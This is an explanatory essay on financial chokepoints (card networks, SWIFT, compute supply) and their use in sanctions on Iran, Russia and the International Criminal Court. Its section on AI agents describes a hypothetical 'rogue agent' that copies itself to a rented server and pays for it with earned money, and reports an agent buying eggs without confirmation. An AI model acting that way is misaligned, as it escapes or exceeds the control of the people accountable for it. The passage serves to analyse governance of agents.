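# Financial chokepoints as levers of control in economies mediated by AI

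## What a chokepoint is, in payments and in computing

A chokepoint is a point in a network that many users must pass through and whose operator can refuse them. The term first referred to straits and mountain passes. Economists and political scientists now also use it for companies and systems, such as the card networks Visa and Mastercard, the bank messaging cooperative SWIFT, and the few firms that make advanced computer chips. Most card payments, cross-border payments and advanced computing go through a small number of these chokepoints. Governments and companies have used them to shut out countries, an international court, publishers, protesters and businesses. Since 2026, banks have also used them against AI agents, which are programs that buy things and take other actions with little human direction.

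An operator can decline a single payment, or it can close the sender's or recipient's account, which makes every later payment fail too. Closing the account usually does far more damage, and it can happen at any point along a payment's route.

### A card purchase

Suppose a customer taps a Visa card in a shop to pay $40 for a pair of shoes. The shop's terminal reads the card number, whose first six to eight digits identify the bank that issued the card, and sends the details to a processor, a company such as Square that handles card data for shops. The processor passes them to the shop's own bank, which the trade calls the acquiring bank. That bank passes them to Visa, and Visa passes them to the customer's bank, the issuing bank, which approves or declines. (The route is the one in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024).)

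Every company on that route can refuse the shop or its payments. The processor can close the shop's account, though many processors compete and the shop may find another. The acquiring bank can end its contract with the shop, or hold part of the takings in reserve if it fears that customers will dispute their charges. The network can decline a payment before the issuing bank sees it, as the American bank Chase explains to its business customers. The network has greater power through its rules. According to *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), Mastercard contracts with banks rather than shops, and holds each bank responsible for the conduct of every processor and agent beneath it. A network that objects to a shop can therefore put pressure on the shop's bank, and the shop has no contract with the network to rely on.

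The issuing bank checks last whether the card is genuine, whether the account is open and in good standing, and whether the customer has enough money or credit. Fraud checks run at several points. All of this takes very little time. Mastercard put its network's average response time in 2012 at 130 milliseconds. The money itself moves between the banks one to three business days later. American Express is the network, the issuing bank and the acquiring bank, so it makes all of these decisions itself.

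A refusal does the most harm when the customer or shop has no alternative, and by that measure the card networks matter more than the banks. Cards issued in the United States by the four big networks carried $11.46 trillion in 2025, Payments Dive reports from industry figures. The Nilson Report's *Mastercard and Visa Cards in the US* (2026) puts Visa's purchase volume at $7.028 trillion and Mastercard's at $2.958 trillion, or about 61% and 26% of that total. In a 2024 antitrust suit, the US Justice Department alleged that more than 60% of American debit card transactions run on Visa's network. The court had not set a trial date by August 2026, according to Payments Dive.

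Europe's dependence differs because the companies are foreign. The European Central Bank's *Most EU countries rely on international card schemes for card payments* (2025) reports that international card schemes handled about 61% of euro area card transactions in 2022. The trade publication Electronic Payments International puts the share of Visa and Mastercard at 47% in 2025, but it counts the value of payments rather than their number. France, Germany, Italy and a few others have strong domestic card systems, while in 13 of the 19 countries in the publication's figures, the two American companies carry at least 96% of card spending.

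### A dollar transfer across borders

Suppose a textile firm in Turkey owes $200,000 to a cotton grower in Brazil. The Turkish firm's bank keeps dollars in an account at a New York bank, its correspondent bank, and sends the correspondent a SWIFT message asking it to pay. The correspondent takes the sum from the Turkish bank's account and sends it to a second New York bank, where the Brazilian grower's bank has a dollar account. The money moves through CHIPS, an American transfer system owned by large banks, or Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. The second New York bank credits the Brazilian bank, which credits the grower. If the two foreign banks share a correspondent, it moves the money from one account to the other on its own books.

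Only messages have crossed the ocean. The dollars went from one New York account to another, and so the payment fell under American law although buyer, seller and cotton never came near the country. Any of the four banks can refuse it. The two in New York must refuse it if the US government has put either party under sanctions that forbid the payment, and they screen names against the government's lists for that reason. (A stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to keep the value of a dollar, can make the same payment without a New York bank, but it has an issuer of its own.)

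SWIFT carries messages between financial institutions but holds no money. According to *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), European banks and American rivals of First National City Bank (now Citibank) set it up in 1973 because they feared having to depend on that bank's messaging system. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used SWIFT to send over 6.5 billion messages a year.

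Despite all that traffic, SWIFT has little discretion. It states that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and must follow EU regulations because Belgian law governs it. The Banque de France lists the grounds on which SWIFT may suspend a member: maintenance, IT security or resilience, a law or legal decision, and breach of contract. Disconnecting a bank also does not forbid anyone to deal with it. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023), guidance on the EU's sanctions against Russia, allows permitted trade with a disconnected bank to continue by paper, fax or email, provided that no asset freeze covers the bank. Such a bank can still reach its dollars, though slowly and awkwardly, as long as it keeps its correspondent banks. If it loses them too, it cannot reach its dollars at all, because nobody in New York will act on its instructions.

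### From chip to model

Artificial intelligence also has a supply chain in which suppliers can refuse service. A company that wants a model to answer its customers' emails sends each one through its account with a model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider can refuse a single request or close the account, with immediate effect.

The provider in turn rents much of its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) from others. The newsletter brianosh reports, citing a securities filing by the rocket company SpaceX, that Anthropic rents 325,000 graphics processors from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month and Google rents 110,000 for $920 million. If these second-hand figures are right, two leading AI rivals depend partly on SpaceX for compute, and SpaceX could end their leases, subject to the contracts.

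Data centres depend on the companies that design advanced chips, such as Nvidia, and those that manufacture them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. These companies can refuse to sell, and a state can forbid them to, as the United States does by restricting exports of the most advanced semiconductors. Such a refusal takes effect more slowly than one by a card network, which can decline any purchase, because chips already delivered keep working. The buyer loses access to the next generation of chips, and to spare parts and support for the present one. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earth minerals, which chips and data centres need, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The United States therefore controls some parts of this supply chain and is vulnerable at others.

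The model provider has the weakest lever, at least where the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work. Rohozinski writes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, a free open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, briefly led the rankings of such models in April 2026. Moonshot AI has no practical way to switch off a copy on somebody else's machine. But running the model takes a large machine, so whoever supplies the hardware has the power to refuse. That is one reason why proposals to regulate AI so often start with hardware. The Bank of England's Denton adds, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, that regulators can detect computing power, measure it and exclude people from it, and that only a few firms supply it.

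### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence is the best-known explanation of why a world economy with millions of firms runs through so few points, and why governments end up controlling them. Norrlöf traced the theory's older roots in Project Syndicate in 2025. Albert Hirschman showed in 1945 how a dominant power can extract concessions from a weaker trading partner, and Susan Strange wrote about the structural power of states that shape the world's financial and production systems. Mark Leonard coined the phrase "weaponizing interdependence" in 2016.

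The opposing view came from liberal scholars of international relations, above all Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. They held that global networks make states depend on each other, that several hubs would compete, and that lopsided relations would even out with time. Farrell and Newman argue that the lopsidedness grows. They picture an economic network as nodes (banks, say) joined by ties, and call the number of a node's ties its degree. In the simplest model of growth, a newcomer links to an existing node with a probability proportional to the ties that node already has:

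P(i) = kᵢ / Σⱼ kⱼ

Here kᵢ is the degree of node i, and the sum runs over all the nodes. A bank with 50 ties is then ten times as likely to connect to the next newcomer as a bank with five, and each new tie adds to its lead. In real networks, other pressures also favor well-connected nodes. A messaging service is worth more to a bank the more banks it can reach, and a rival with a better product must persuade many users to switch at once.

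In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT, a cooperative, held a monopoly and made it open its membership. More institutions joined, and SWIFT became even harder to do without.

Companies built these hubs to save money or to dominate a market. States later discovered other uses for them, and Farrell and Newman distinguish two. The panopticon effect, which they name after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone, is the power to gather information that passes through a hub. In 1992, SWIFT refused to give its records to an international anti-money-laundering body. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT, which had a mirror data centre in Virginia, and for years SWIFT secretly gave the Treasury data for tracing terrorist money. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise others' use of a hub, as when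 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

Both effects require a hub. The oil market has many sellers and no single point of control, so nobody can shut a country out of it in this way. According to the theory, a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that can give the hub orders. The European Union fully meets only the first condition. SWIFT's headquarters are near Brussels, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and its members have had to agree unanimously before it could act.

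Farrell and Newman tested the argument on two cases, in what they call a "plausibility probe". In finance, the United States and its allies both monitored others and cut them off. On the internet, the United States used its jurisdiction over the dominant companies to collect data on a vast scale, but it seldom ordered them to cut anyone off. Farrell and Newman attribute this to missing legal powers at home and to a belief in Washington that an open internet served American interests. The case does not show how much each reason mattered. The contrast between finance and the internet does count against the idea that American power here comes only from the size of the American market, since that market was equally large in both cases. Also, if the United States had been able to close only its own market to Iran, Iranian banks could have turned to partners elsewhere.

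In this account, only states weaponize interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it more loosely, as a condition in which "an actor" exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That definition includes a card network or chip company that refuses customers for its own reasons.

Farrell and Newman also expected chokepoints to become less effective with use. Targets would look for ways around the hubs, and the most serious threat would come from American allies in Europe, who have the means to build alternatives. There are signs of this. In an April 2026 lecture, *The digital euro in a fragmenting world*, Cipollone (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, named three weaknesses in European payments: disconnection by a foreign provider, the reach of foreign law and the market power of the card companies.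 He proposed a public digital currency as the remedy, but the EU had not yet passed the law it needs. By 2025, Farrell and Newman were writing in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* that rivals had also learned to use chokepoints, and that the United States was finding out what it is like to be a target.

### Secondary sanctions and over-compliance

Ordinary sanctions bind the citizens, companies and territory of the state that imposes them. Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state threatens against foreigners who deal with someone it has sanctioned. Suppose the Turkish bank handles a lira payment for an Iranian customer, with no Americans or dollars involved. The United States can still threaten to bar American banks from keeping the Turkish bank's dollar account, which a bank with an international business can hardly do without. When Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran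 in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms even if they had no presence in the United States. Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

Threats of this size lead banks to over-comply. To avoid any risk of a penalty, they refuse more customers or payments than the law requires, including customers who have done nothing wrong.

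To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a customer earns a bank €500 a year, and serving that customer carries a 0.01% chance each year of a €1 billion penalty. The expected loss is 0.0001 × €1,000,000,000 = €100,000 a year, two hundred times what the customer brings in, so the bank drops the customer.

The bank would expect to profit from the customer only if it believed the chance of a penalty was below one in two million. Careful checks might reduce the risk that far. If they cut it to one in ten million, the expected loss falls to €100, and the customer is worth keeping as long as the checks cost less than €400 a year. The checks are worth paying for when the customer is a large company that pays the bank millions in fees, but often not when it is a student or small charity whose birthplace or field of work looks risky, so over-compliance falls hardest on people with little money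 in the bank.

Real banks cannot know these probabilities, and regulators tend to punish patterns of conduct more than single accounts, so no bank does this sum for each customer. The incentives are still lopsided, because the bank would pay the whole penalty but leaves the customer's harm from a closed account out of its calculation. Since no official ordered the closure, the customer has no official decision to appeal.

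### AI agents

Until recently, all the parties to such a payment were people or organisations. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as purchases, with little human direction. Denton borrows a fuller description from Chan and colleagues (2023), who treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it pursues goals without explicit instructions on how to reach them, acts without a human in the loop, behaves as if designed for a particular objective, and plans a sequence of steps over time. A program that pays the same electricity bill every month has almost no agency, while one that chooses the shop, goods and delivery slot when a user tells it to restock the kitchen for under €80 has a good deal.

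Unauthorised agents are easy to confuse with rogue agents. An unauthorised agent is one that its user permits but the bank or shop forbids, such as a shopping assistant that logs in with its owner's password to a site whose terms exclude automated buyers. The owner is accountable for it, having wanted the purchase, and can stop the agent and will get the bill. A rogue agent acts outside the instructions and control of any accountable person. An example would be an agent that had copied itself to a rented server and paid the rent with money it had earned.

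Many failures fall short of that. Denton recounts how a *Washington Post* journalist's agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. The agent had gone beyond its instructions, but it was spending its user's money through the user's account, and the user could shut it down.

Ordinary card checks do not distinguish a rogue agent from the shopping assistant. They establish that a card is valid, that the account is open and that the money is there. Both agents would pass with a working card number, unless a fraud check happened to catch the rogue one. Denton's proposal to govern agents through the payment system therefore depends on the card networks determining whether a person or a program is paying, and on whose behalf, which they were never built to do.

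## Russia and Iran: shutting countries out of the dollar system

In 2012 Iran became the first country to lose access to SWIFT because of sanctions. Russia, which lost part of its access in 2022, is the largest country to be cut off in this way. American and European governments gave the orders, and SWIFT, banks, insurers and card networks carried them out. The United States has used this lever on Iran twice, under very different conditions.

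### Iran loses SWIFT in 2012

SWIFT had turned down earlier requests to expel banks. In 2004, human rights groups urged it to cut off banks belonging to Myanmar's military rulers. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, report that SWIFT declined because no EU law restricted Myanmar's access.

Washington and Brussels both acted to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT. In February 2012 American legislators moved to authorise sanctions on anyone who carried financial messages for listed Iranian banks, including SWIFT. SWIFT said it would act once the EU had clarified its position. On March 15 the EU Council forbade it to serve the Iranian banks on the EU's own list. Swift (2012) announced the cut-off the same day, and it took effect two days later. Iran's 19 member banks and their 25 affiliates had accounted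 for about two million payments in 2010, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks*.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimates in *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) that Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, the lowest level since 1986, and that its oil revenue fell from $95 billion to $69 billion. These figures do not isolate SWIFT's part in the fall. In the same months the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States and its allies sanctioned Iran's central bank, and the EU barred its insurers from covering Iranian cargoes. The EIA calls the insurance ban particularly effective, because it affected Asian refiners whose own governments had imposed no embargo. European insurers dominated the market for tanker cover, so they were a chokepoint too.

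Buyers easily replaced Iranian oil. EIA's *Under sanctions, Iran’s crude oil exports have nearly halved in three years* (2015) traces the replacement barrels to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Nigeria, Angola and Iraq. Crude prices stayed above $100 a barrel from mid-2012 until late 2014, so Iran at least earned a good price on what it could still sell. Its exports fell to a low of just under 1.3 million barrels a day in 2013. Iran signed a nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers in 2015, and SWIFT reconnected its banks in 2016. Sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though in 2013 Iranians had also elected a president who campaigned on a deal.

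Iranian banks could challenge EU sanctions in court. Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest, persuaded the EU's General Court in January 2013 that the Council had not justified putting it on the sanctions list. The Council appealed, and the bank stayed on the list until it was removed under the nuclear agreement in January 2016. The bank won the appeal a month later.

### The second cut-off, in 2018

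The United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and gave SWIFT six months to drop the Iranian banks again or face sanctions. No European law required SWIFT to act. The EU had stayed in the agreement and tried to stop SWIFT from complying, using a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. SWIFT suspended the banks in November. According to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018), SWIFT mentioned only the "stability and integrity of the global financial system" in its statement.

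What happened does not fit SWIFT's description of itself as a utility that follows EU law and makes no sanctions decisions. SWIFT had already departed from that description in 2017, when it disconnected the last North Korean banks without any legal order, explaining only that they no longer met its operating criteria. Farrell and Newman's theory requires a state to have jurisdiction over a hub, but here the United States succeeded in Belgium by threatening a cooperative whose members all need dollars.

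Buyers cut their purchases of Iranian oil before SWIFT acted. Tanker data that the EIA published in 2018 show Iran's exports falling from 2.7 million barrels a day in June to 1.9 million in September, although the agency was unsure that sanctions explained the whole drop. The United States let some countries keep buying until May 2019. This time, Iran also earned less for each barrel it sold, as the average OPEC price stayed under $60 in the first months (Iran Times, 2019).

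EIA's *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025) gives the following estimates for crude oil and condensate (a very light oil). The revenue figures do not account for the discounts Iran had to offer.

| Year | Exports (thousand barrels a day) | Revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,014 | 51 |
| 2019 | 704 | 11 |
| 2020 | 370 | 5 |
| 2021 | 846 | 19 |
| 2022 | 992 | 38 |
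| 2023 | 1,327 | 42 |
| 2024 | 1,483 | 43 |

The pandemic, which cut world demand for oil, accounts for part of the 2020 figure.

France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to get round the cut-off. It matched payments so that no money had to cross the border. A European importer of Iranian goods would pay a European exporter to Iran, and an Iranian importer of European goods would pay an Iranian exporter to Europe. The first transaction, for medical equipment, came in March 2020. Few companies with American customers wanted to risk a second transaction, and the owners wound INSTEX up in 2023.

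China's independent refineries did far more for Iran by buying its oil. *Iran's Exports Under Sanctions* (Stanford Iran 2040 Project, 2026) describes how tankers under obscured ownership switch off their transponders and transfer oil from ship to ship at sea, shell companies in places with loose customer checks issue the invoices, and Chinese regional banks settle in yuan. Barter accounted for 32% of oil exports in Iran's budget for the year from March 2025, and much of the benefit went to contractors tied to the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that the sanctions most aim to weaken.

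By the project's count, Iran's exports in 2024 exceeded their level under the nuclear agreement. In the EIA's narrower series, they were still below their 2018 level. Estimates differ because the trade is concealed, and they also differ on how much evasion costs Iran. According to official Iranian figures, Iran loses 13% to 18% of its oil revenue, which on the EIA's $43 billion for 2024 would be between $5.6 billion and $7.7 billion. *Iranian Petroleum Exports Under Shifting U.S. Sanctions Regimes*, from the Washington energy research group EPRINC, puts the discount at only $2 to $4 a barrel, while the trade press reported $13 to $20 in September 2023.

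The Stanford project attributes much of the recovery to Washington, which relaxed enforcement from 2021 to reopen nuclear talks and steady its relations with China. If that is right, the United States was using the lever less forcefully in those years, and the lever itself had not weakened.

### Russia in 2022: reserves, SWIFT and cards

A central bank's foreign reserves are mostly entries in other institutions' books. In February 2022 Russia had about $640 billion in reserves, made up of gold in its own vaults, bonds in foreign depositories, and deposits at foreign banks and central banks. On February 28, four days after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and the EU barred their institutions from carrying out transactions for the Bank of Russia. The bank could no longer sell its bonds, most of which were held at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels, even though nobody had seized them.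 It lost the use of about $300 billion, nearly half its reserves, but could still use its gold and yuan.

For almost four years, EU members had to renew the freeze unanimously every six months. In December 2025 they made it open-ended. The Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow that month, but it has little prospect of enforcing a Russian judgment in Europe.

Russia's removal from SWIFT was partial. On EU orders, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian banks on March 12, 2022, and three more in June. The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the EU spared Gazprombank both times because European companies paid for gas through it. Using bank data, Bandyopadhyay and Heywood (2024) found that cross-border payments to newly sanctioned parties fell sharply but not to zero, and that the exemptions for oil and gas had a significant effect.

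On March 5, 2022, Visa and Mastercard announced that they would suspend all their Russian business, although no sanctions law required it. Russians kept paying with Visa and Mastercard cards in Russian shops because of events in 2014.

In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States sanctioned a Russian bank and the owners of another, and Visa and Mastercard stopped processing the banks' cards without warning. Russia then passed a law that set up a National Payment Card System under its central bank and required the foreign networks to route domestic purchases through it. From 2015, when a customer used a Russian bank's Visa card in a Moscow shop, the shop's bank sent the request to the Russian system, which passed it to the customer's bank. Visa's network was not involved, so Visa could not block the payment. The system launched its own card brand, Mir, at the end of 2015.

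The departure therefore disrupted only cross-border payments. Russian banks' cards stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and foreign visitors' cards stopped working in Russia. Mir was a partial substitute abroad until September 2022, when the US Treasury warned that foreign banks could face sanctions for supporting it. Two large Turkish banks dropped it within days.

### What the measures did to trade, output and the rouble

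Russia's economy did much better than forecasters had expected. Alexei Kudrin, a former Russian finance minister, had estimated in 2014 that losing SWIFT could reduce Russia's output by 5%, and in April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast a fall of 8.5% for the year. Official statistics show that output fell by 1.2% in 2022 and grew by 3.6% in 2023. Itskhoki and Ribakova (2025), in *The Economics of Sanctions*, call the economic impact mixed and conclude that the sanctions had so far failed to change Russia's behaviour significantly.

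These output figures make Russia's economy look stronger than it is, since a shell fired in Ukraine counts as production in the same way as a new refrigerator. *The Russian economy in 2025* (Ribakova and Risinger, 2025) attributes the economy's continued growth to militarization. Output figures alone also cannot separate the effect of the SWIFT cut-off from the effects of the reserve freeze, the export bans and the departure of hundreds of Western companies.

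Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, used data on individual bank accounts in the system through which euro area banks settle large payments. Sanctions reduced the number of accounts that dealt with the listed Russian banks and the sums moved through the remaining ones. Exclusion from SWIFT in 2022 had the largest effect of all the measures, larger than that of the milder sanctions of 2014. However, the study covers only euro payments through one system, and Drott and Goldbach (2023), in *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia*, state that they did not investigate evasion. In these data, a payment rerouted through a bank in Dubai looks the same as one that never happened. Bandyopadhyay and Heywood looked for such shifts and found evidence of displacement.

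Another group of researchers, writing for interest.co.nz, tracked Russia's exports and reserves month by month from March 2020 to February 2024. Export revenue stayed high for a time after the SWIFT exclusion. The researchers attribute much of this to the worldwide surge in oil prices, though some observers credited Russia's own messaging system.

The rouble's exchange rate was a poor measure of whether sanctions on Russia worked. The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar before the invasion to about 120 in March 2022, then recovered to near 50 by the end of June, stronger than before the war. Many people took the fall as proof that sanctions worked and the recovery as proof that they had failed. Itskhoki and Mukhin (2025), in *Sanctions and the Exchange Rate*, show with a model fitted to data why neither conclusion follows. Limits on a country's exports, or a freeze on its assets, reduce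 its supply of foreign currency, so its own currency falls. Limits on its imports reduce its demand for foreign currency, so its own currency rises. In their model, the two kinds of sanctions can do exactly the same harm to households and to the government's budget while moving the exchange rate in opposite directions. Russia faced the asset freeze first, then lost many of its imports while oil money still came in. The strong rouble that summer was partly a sign that Russians could not buy what they wanted from abroad.

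### The ways round

Russia mainly hoped to replace the dollar with the yuan. By 2024 the yuan accounted for nearly half of Russia's foreign trade settlements and was the most traded currency on the Moscow exchange. A Chinese importer can pay a Russian exporter in yuan without going through a New York bank, so American law does not directly govern the payment.

Secondary sanctions also disrupted Russia's trade in yuan. The United States tightened them in June 2024, and Chinese banks that wanted to keep their dollar accounts began to freeze Russian payments and send money back. Meduza's *Russia’s plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the yuan's share of settlements for Russian exports has since halved to 22%. Russia now receives 69% of its export revenue from Asia in roubles. This protects the exporter but shifts the difficulty to whoever sells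 roubles to the foreign buyer. Many payments to China now go through intermediaries rather than directly between banks, and companies that arrange them told Bloomberg that none of the remaining channels is reliable. *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026) describes the same tightening of checks in June.

Russia's messaging system, SPFS, began in 2014, when the European Parliament called for Russia's exclusion from SWIFT. More than 400 banks had joined by 2022, most of them Russian or from former Soviet republics. In 2021, SPFS carried about 20% of domestic transfers. Like the card system, it protected domestic payments but did much less for cross-border ones, which require the foreign bank to join too.

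China's system, CIPS, is much bigger and has a different purpose, to promote the yuan. It both carries messages and settles payments. It handled about 80 trillion yuan ($12.7 trillion) in 2021 and about 175 trillion in 2024, according to China's central bank. Cipriani and colleagues put its volume in the period they studied at well under 1% of SWIFT's, and note that most CIPS payments still used SWIFT messages because many firms had no CIPS terminal. Only one Chinese bank had joined SPFS, Russia's system.

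Stablecoins are the newest route and the hardest to measure. The Russian payments company A7, partly owned by the state bank Promsvyazbank, backs a rouble token called A7A5 that a firm in Kyrgyzstan has issued since early 2025. Issuers of dollar stablecoins can freeze them, a risk that a rouble token avoids. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $93.3 billion of A7A5 transfers in less than a year. That total overstates the trade A7A5 paid for, perhaps by a lot, because it counts the same token each time it moves. In October 2026 A7 launched a service linking crypto with bank transfers, according to the *SWIFT* news page of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

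### Iran in 2026

Iran's oil exports had recovered to about two million barrels a day by early 2026, according to EPRINC, despite the return of UN sanctions in 2025. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), China bought about 90% of them, a trade worth roughly $31.5 billion in 2025, equal to 45% of Iran's state budget.

Then the United States went to war with Iran, and in April 2026 its navy blockaded Iranian ports. Shipments to China fell from 1.8 million barrels a day to about 160,000 in May, according to Bloomberg's *Iran’s Oil Lifeline Faces ‘Biggest Test Yet’ as China Steps Back* (2026). Weak demand from Chinese refiners and new American sanctions on one of the largest, Hengli, contributed. In August the US Treasury began a further campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. Three days later, Iran's oil minister said that deliveries were continuing, according to PressTV's *Iran confirms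 continued oil deliveries to customers* (2026). By November the Treasury claimed that no Iranian oil had been loaded since the campaign started. Both claims could have been true in those first days, since tankers already at sea could still make deliveries. The steepest fall in Iranian exports since 2012 came when the United States added a naval blockade to its financial sanctions.

Iran still has some access to the dollar. PressTV's *US unable to cut Iran’s access to dollar-based banking services* (2026), an Iranian state broadcaster's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that billions of dollars still move through intermediaries with links to American banks. On November 23 the Treasury sanctioned 22 companies and institutions and eight people in such networks, many of them in Dubai. Schuler (2026) notes in *U.S. Targets Financial Networks Behind Iran’s Tanker Fleet and Oil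 Trade* that earlier rounds focused on tankers and shipping firms. One new target, the Iran Center for Exchange of Currency and Gold, matches exporters who have foreign currency with importers who need it, and reportedly supports tens of billions of dollars of trade a year, some of it in yuan and roubles.

### Does use wear the lever out?

Norrlöf argues in Project Syndicate that states that exploit other countries' dependence on them will eventually destroy it, as those countries retreat into rival blocs. Farrell and Newman expected something similar. A Forbes article, available in Russian as ИноСМИ's *США хотели прижать Россию — и поплатились* (2026), applies the argument to Russia, saying that Washington expected the SWIFT cut-off to put pressure on the Kremlin, but Moscow built another route for its payments.

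The evidence for the opposing view is that the dollar's share of world payments has held up. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of 89% of currency trades in April 2025, up from 88% in April 2022. Its share of the value of SWIFT payments rose from about 39% at the end of 2020 to about half in early 2025. Meduza reports that the yuan's share of global payments rose after the invasion but has returned to its prewar level.

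These figures are weaker evidence than they look. SWIFT counts only payments sent over its own network, so a payment that moves to CIPS messages or to a stablecoin drops out of the total, which makes the dollar's share look larger. Russia also accounted for only about 1.5% of SWIFT's flows before the war, so the world totals would barely change even if Russia and Iran both gave up the dollar altogether.

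The dollar's share of the reserves that central banks report to the International Monetary Fund fell from about 59% at the end of 2021 to about 57% in 2025, continuing a decline that began around 2000. Central banks also bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the World Gold Council, roughly double the annual average of the preceding decade. Gold held at home is one of the few reserves that no foreign government can freeze, though a rising gold price and fear of inflation also encouraged the purchases.

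Financial sanctions lose force against countries they have already hit, and they lose it fastest where the target can replace the service within its own borders. Visa and Mastercard can no longer stop a purchase in Moscow, a power they lost after using it in 2014 against two modest-sized banks. Russia sells much of its oil in roubles, so a new American ban on dollar payments would do it little further harm. Iran has spent over a decade building a trade that runs on small banks and shell companies with no American business to lose.

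The threat of exclusion from the dollar system has held up much better against third parties. China had its own currency, its own payment system (CIPS), and a political interest in helping Russia, yet its banks returned Russian payments when the United States threatened their dollar accounts. A bigger CIPS will not change that choice as long as a Chinese bank earns more from its dollar business than from its Russian customers. A sign of erosion would be a large bank keeping its Russian customers despite an American threat.

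## US sanctions on the International Criminal Court and its judges

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and the crime of aggression. It exists under a treaty, the Rome Statute, which 125 states have joined, but not the United States or Israel. In February 2025 President Trump began imposing financial sanctions on the court's officials, and in October 2026 his administration sanctioned the court itself. Russia and Iran could fall back on oil, their own payment systems and Chinese buyers when they were sanctioned, but the court has nothing to sell and no currency, and its judges live on salaries paid into ordinary bank accounts.

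### From one prosecutor to the whole court

On February 6, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which put the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, on the US sanctions list. The order also lets the secretary of state list any foreigner who takes part in the court's efforts to investigate Americans, or citizens of allies such as Israel, without their governments' consent.

Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president freeze foreigners' property after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad. A sanctions bill passed the House in January 2025 by 243 votes to 140 but fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, according to law professor Kai Ambos (*The Sanctioning of Law*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). Trump had also sanctioned court officials in 2020, and President Biden lifted those sanctions the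 next year.

The list then grew in steps. The dates below come from Ambos, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)* and, for the court's president, AFP's *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

| Date | Added to the US sanctions list |
|---|---|
| February 6, 2025 | Karim Khan, chief prosecutor |
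| June 5, 2025 | Four judges |
| July 9, 2025 | Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories |
| August 20, 2025 | Two judges, one of them Nicolas Guillou of France, and both deputy prosecutors |
| September 4, 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups |
| December 18, 2025 | Two appeal judges |
| August 18, 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer |
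| October 9, 2026 | The court itself |

The United States argues that a court created by treaty has no power over citizens of a country that has not consented to the treaty. The court answers that its power depends on where the crime took place. A foreigner who robs a shop in Kabul can be tried there whatever his own government thinks, and Afghanistan, as a member, has delegated that power to the court. Palestine is also a member. Some American lawyers reply that Afghanistan had agreed not to try American soldiers, and so could not delegate the power to do so. This argument has some force for Afghanistan but does not obviously apply to Gaza.

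The Afghan investigation was also no longer much of a threat to Americans, because in September 2021 Khan had set aside the part concerning them to concentrate on the Taliban. Ambos concludes that the sanctions are really about Israel, above all the November 2024 arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant.

The choice of judges supports the view that Washington was penalising them for particular rulings. It sanctioned two appeal judges three days after they helped to reject an Israeli challenge, and the State Department cited their votes as a reason. By then, Washington had not sanctioned an Italian judge who played a key part in refusing to open the Afghan investigation in 2019.

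### How a US listing works in Europe

Guillou was on the panel that issued the warrants. In *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare*, Corlin reports Guillou's account that Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France a few hours after he made it, because he was under sanctions. Expedia was the only American party to the booking, since Guillou and the hotel were both French.

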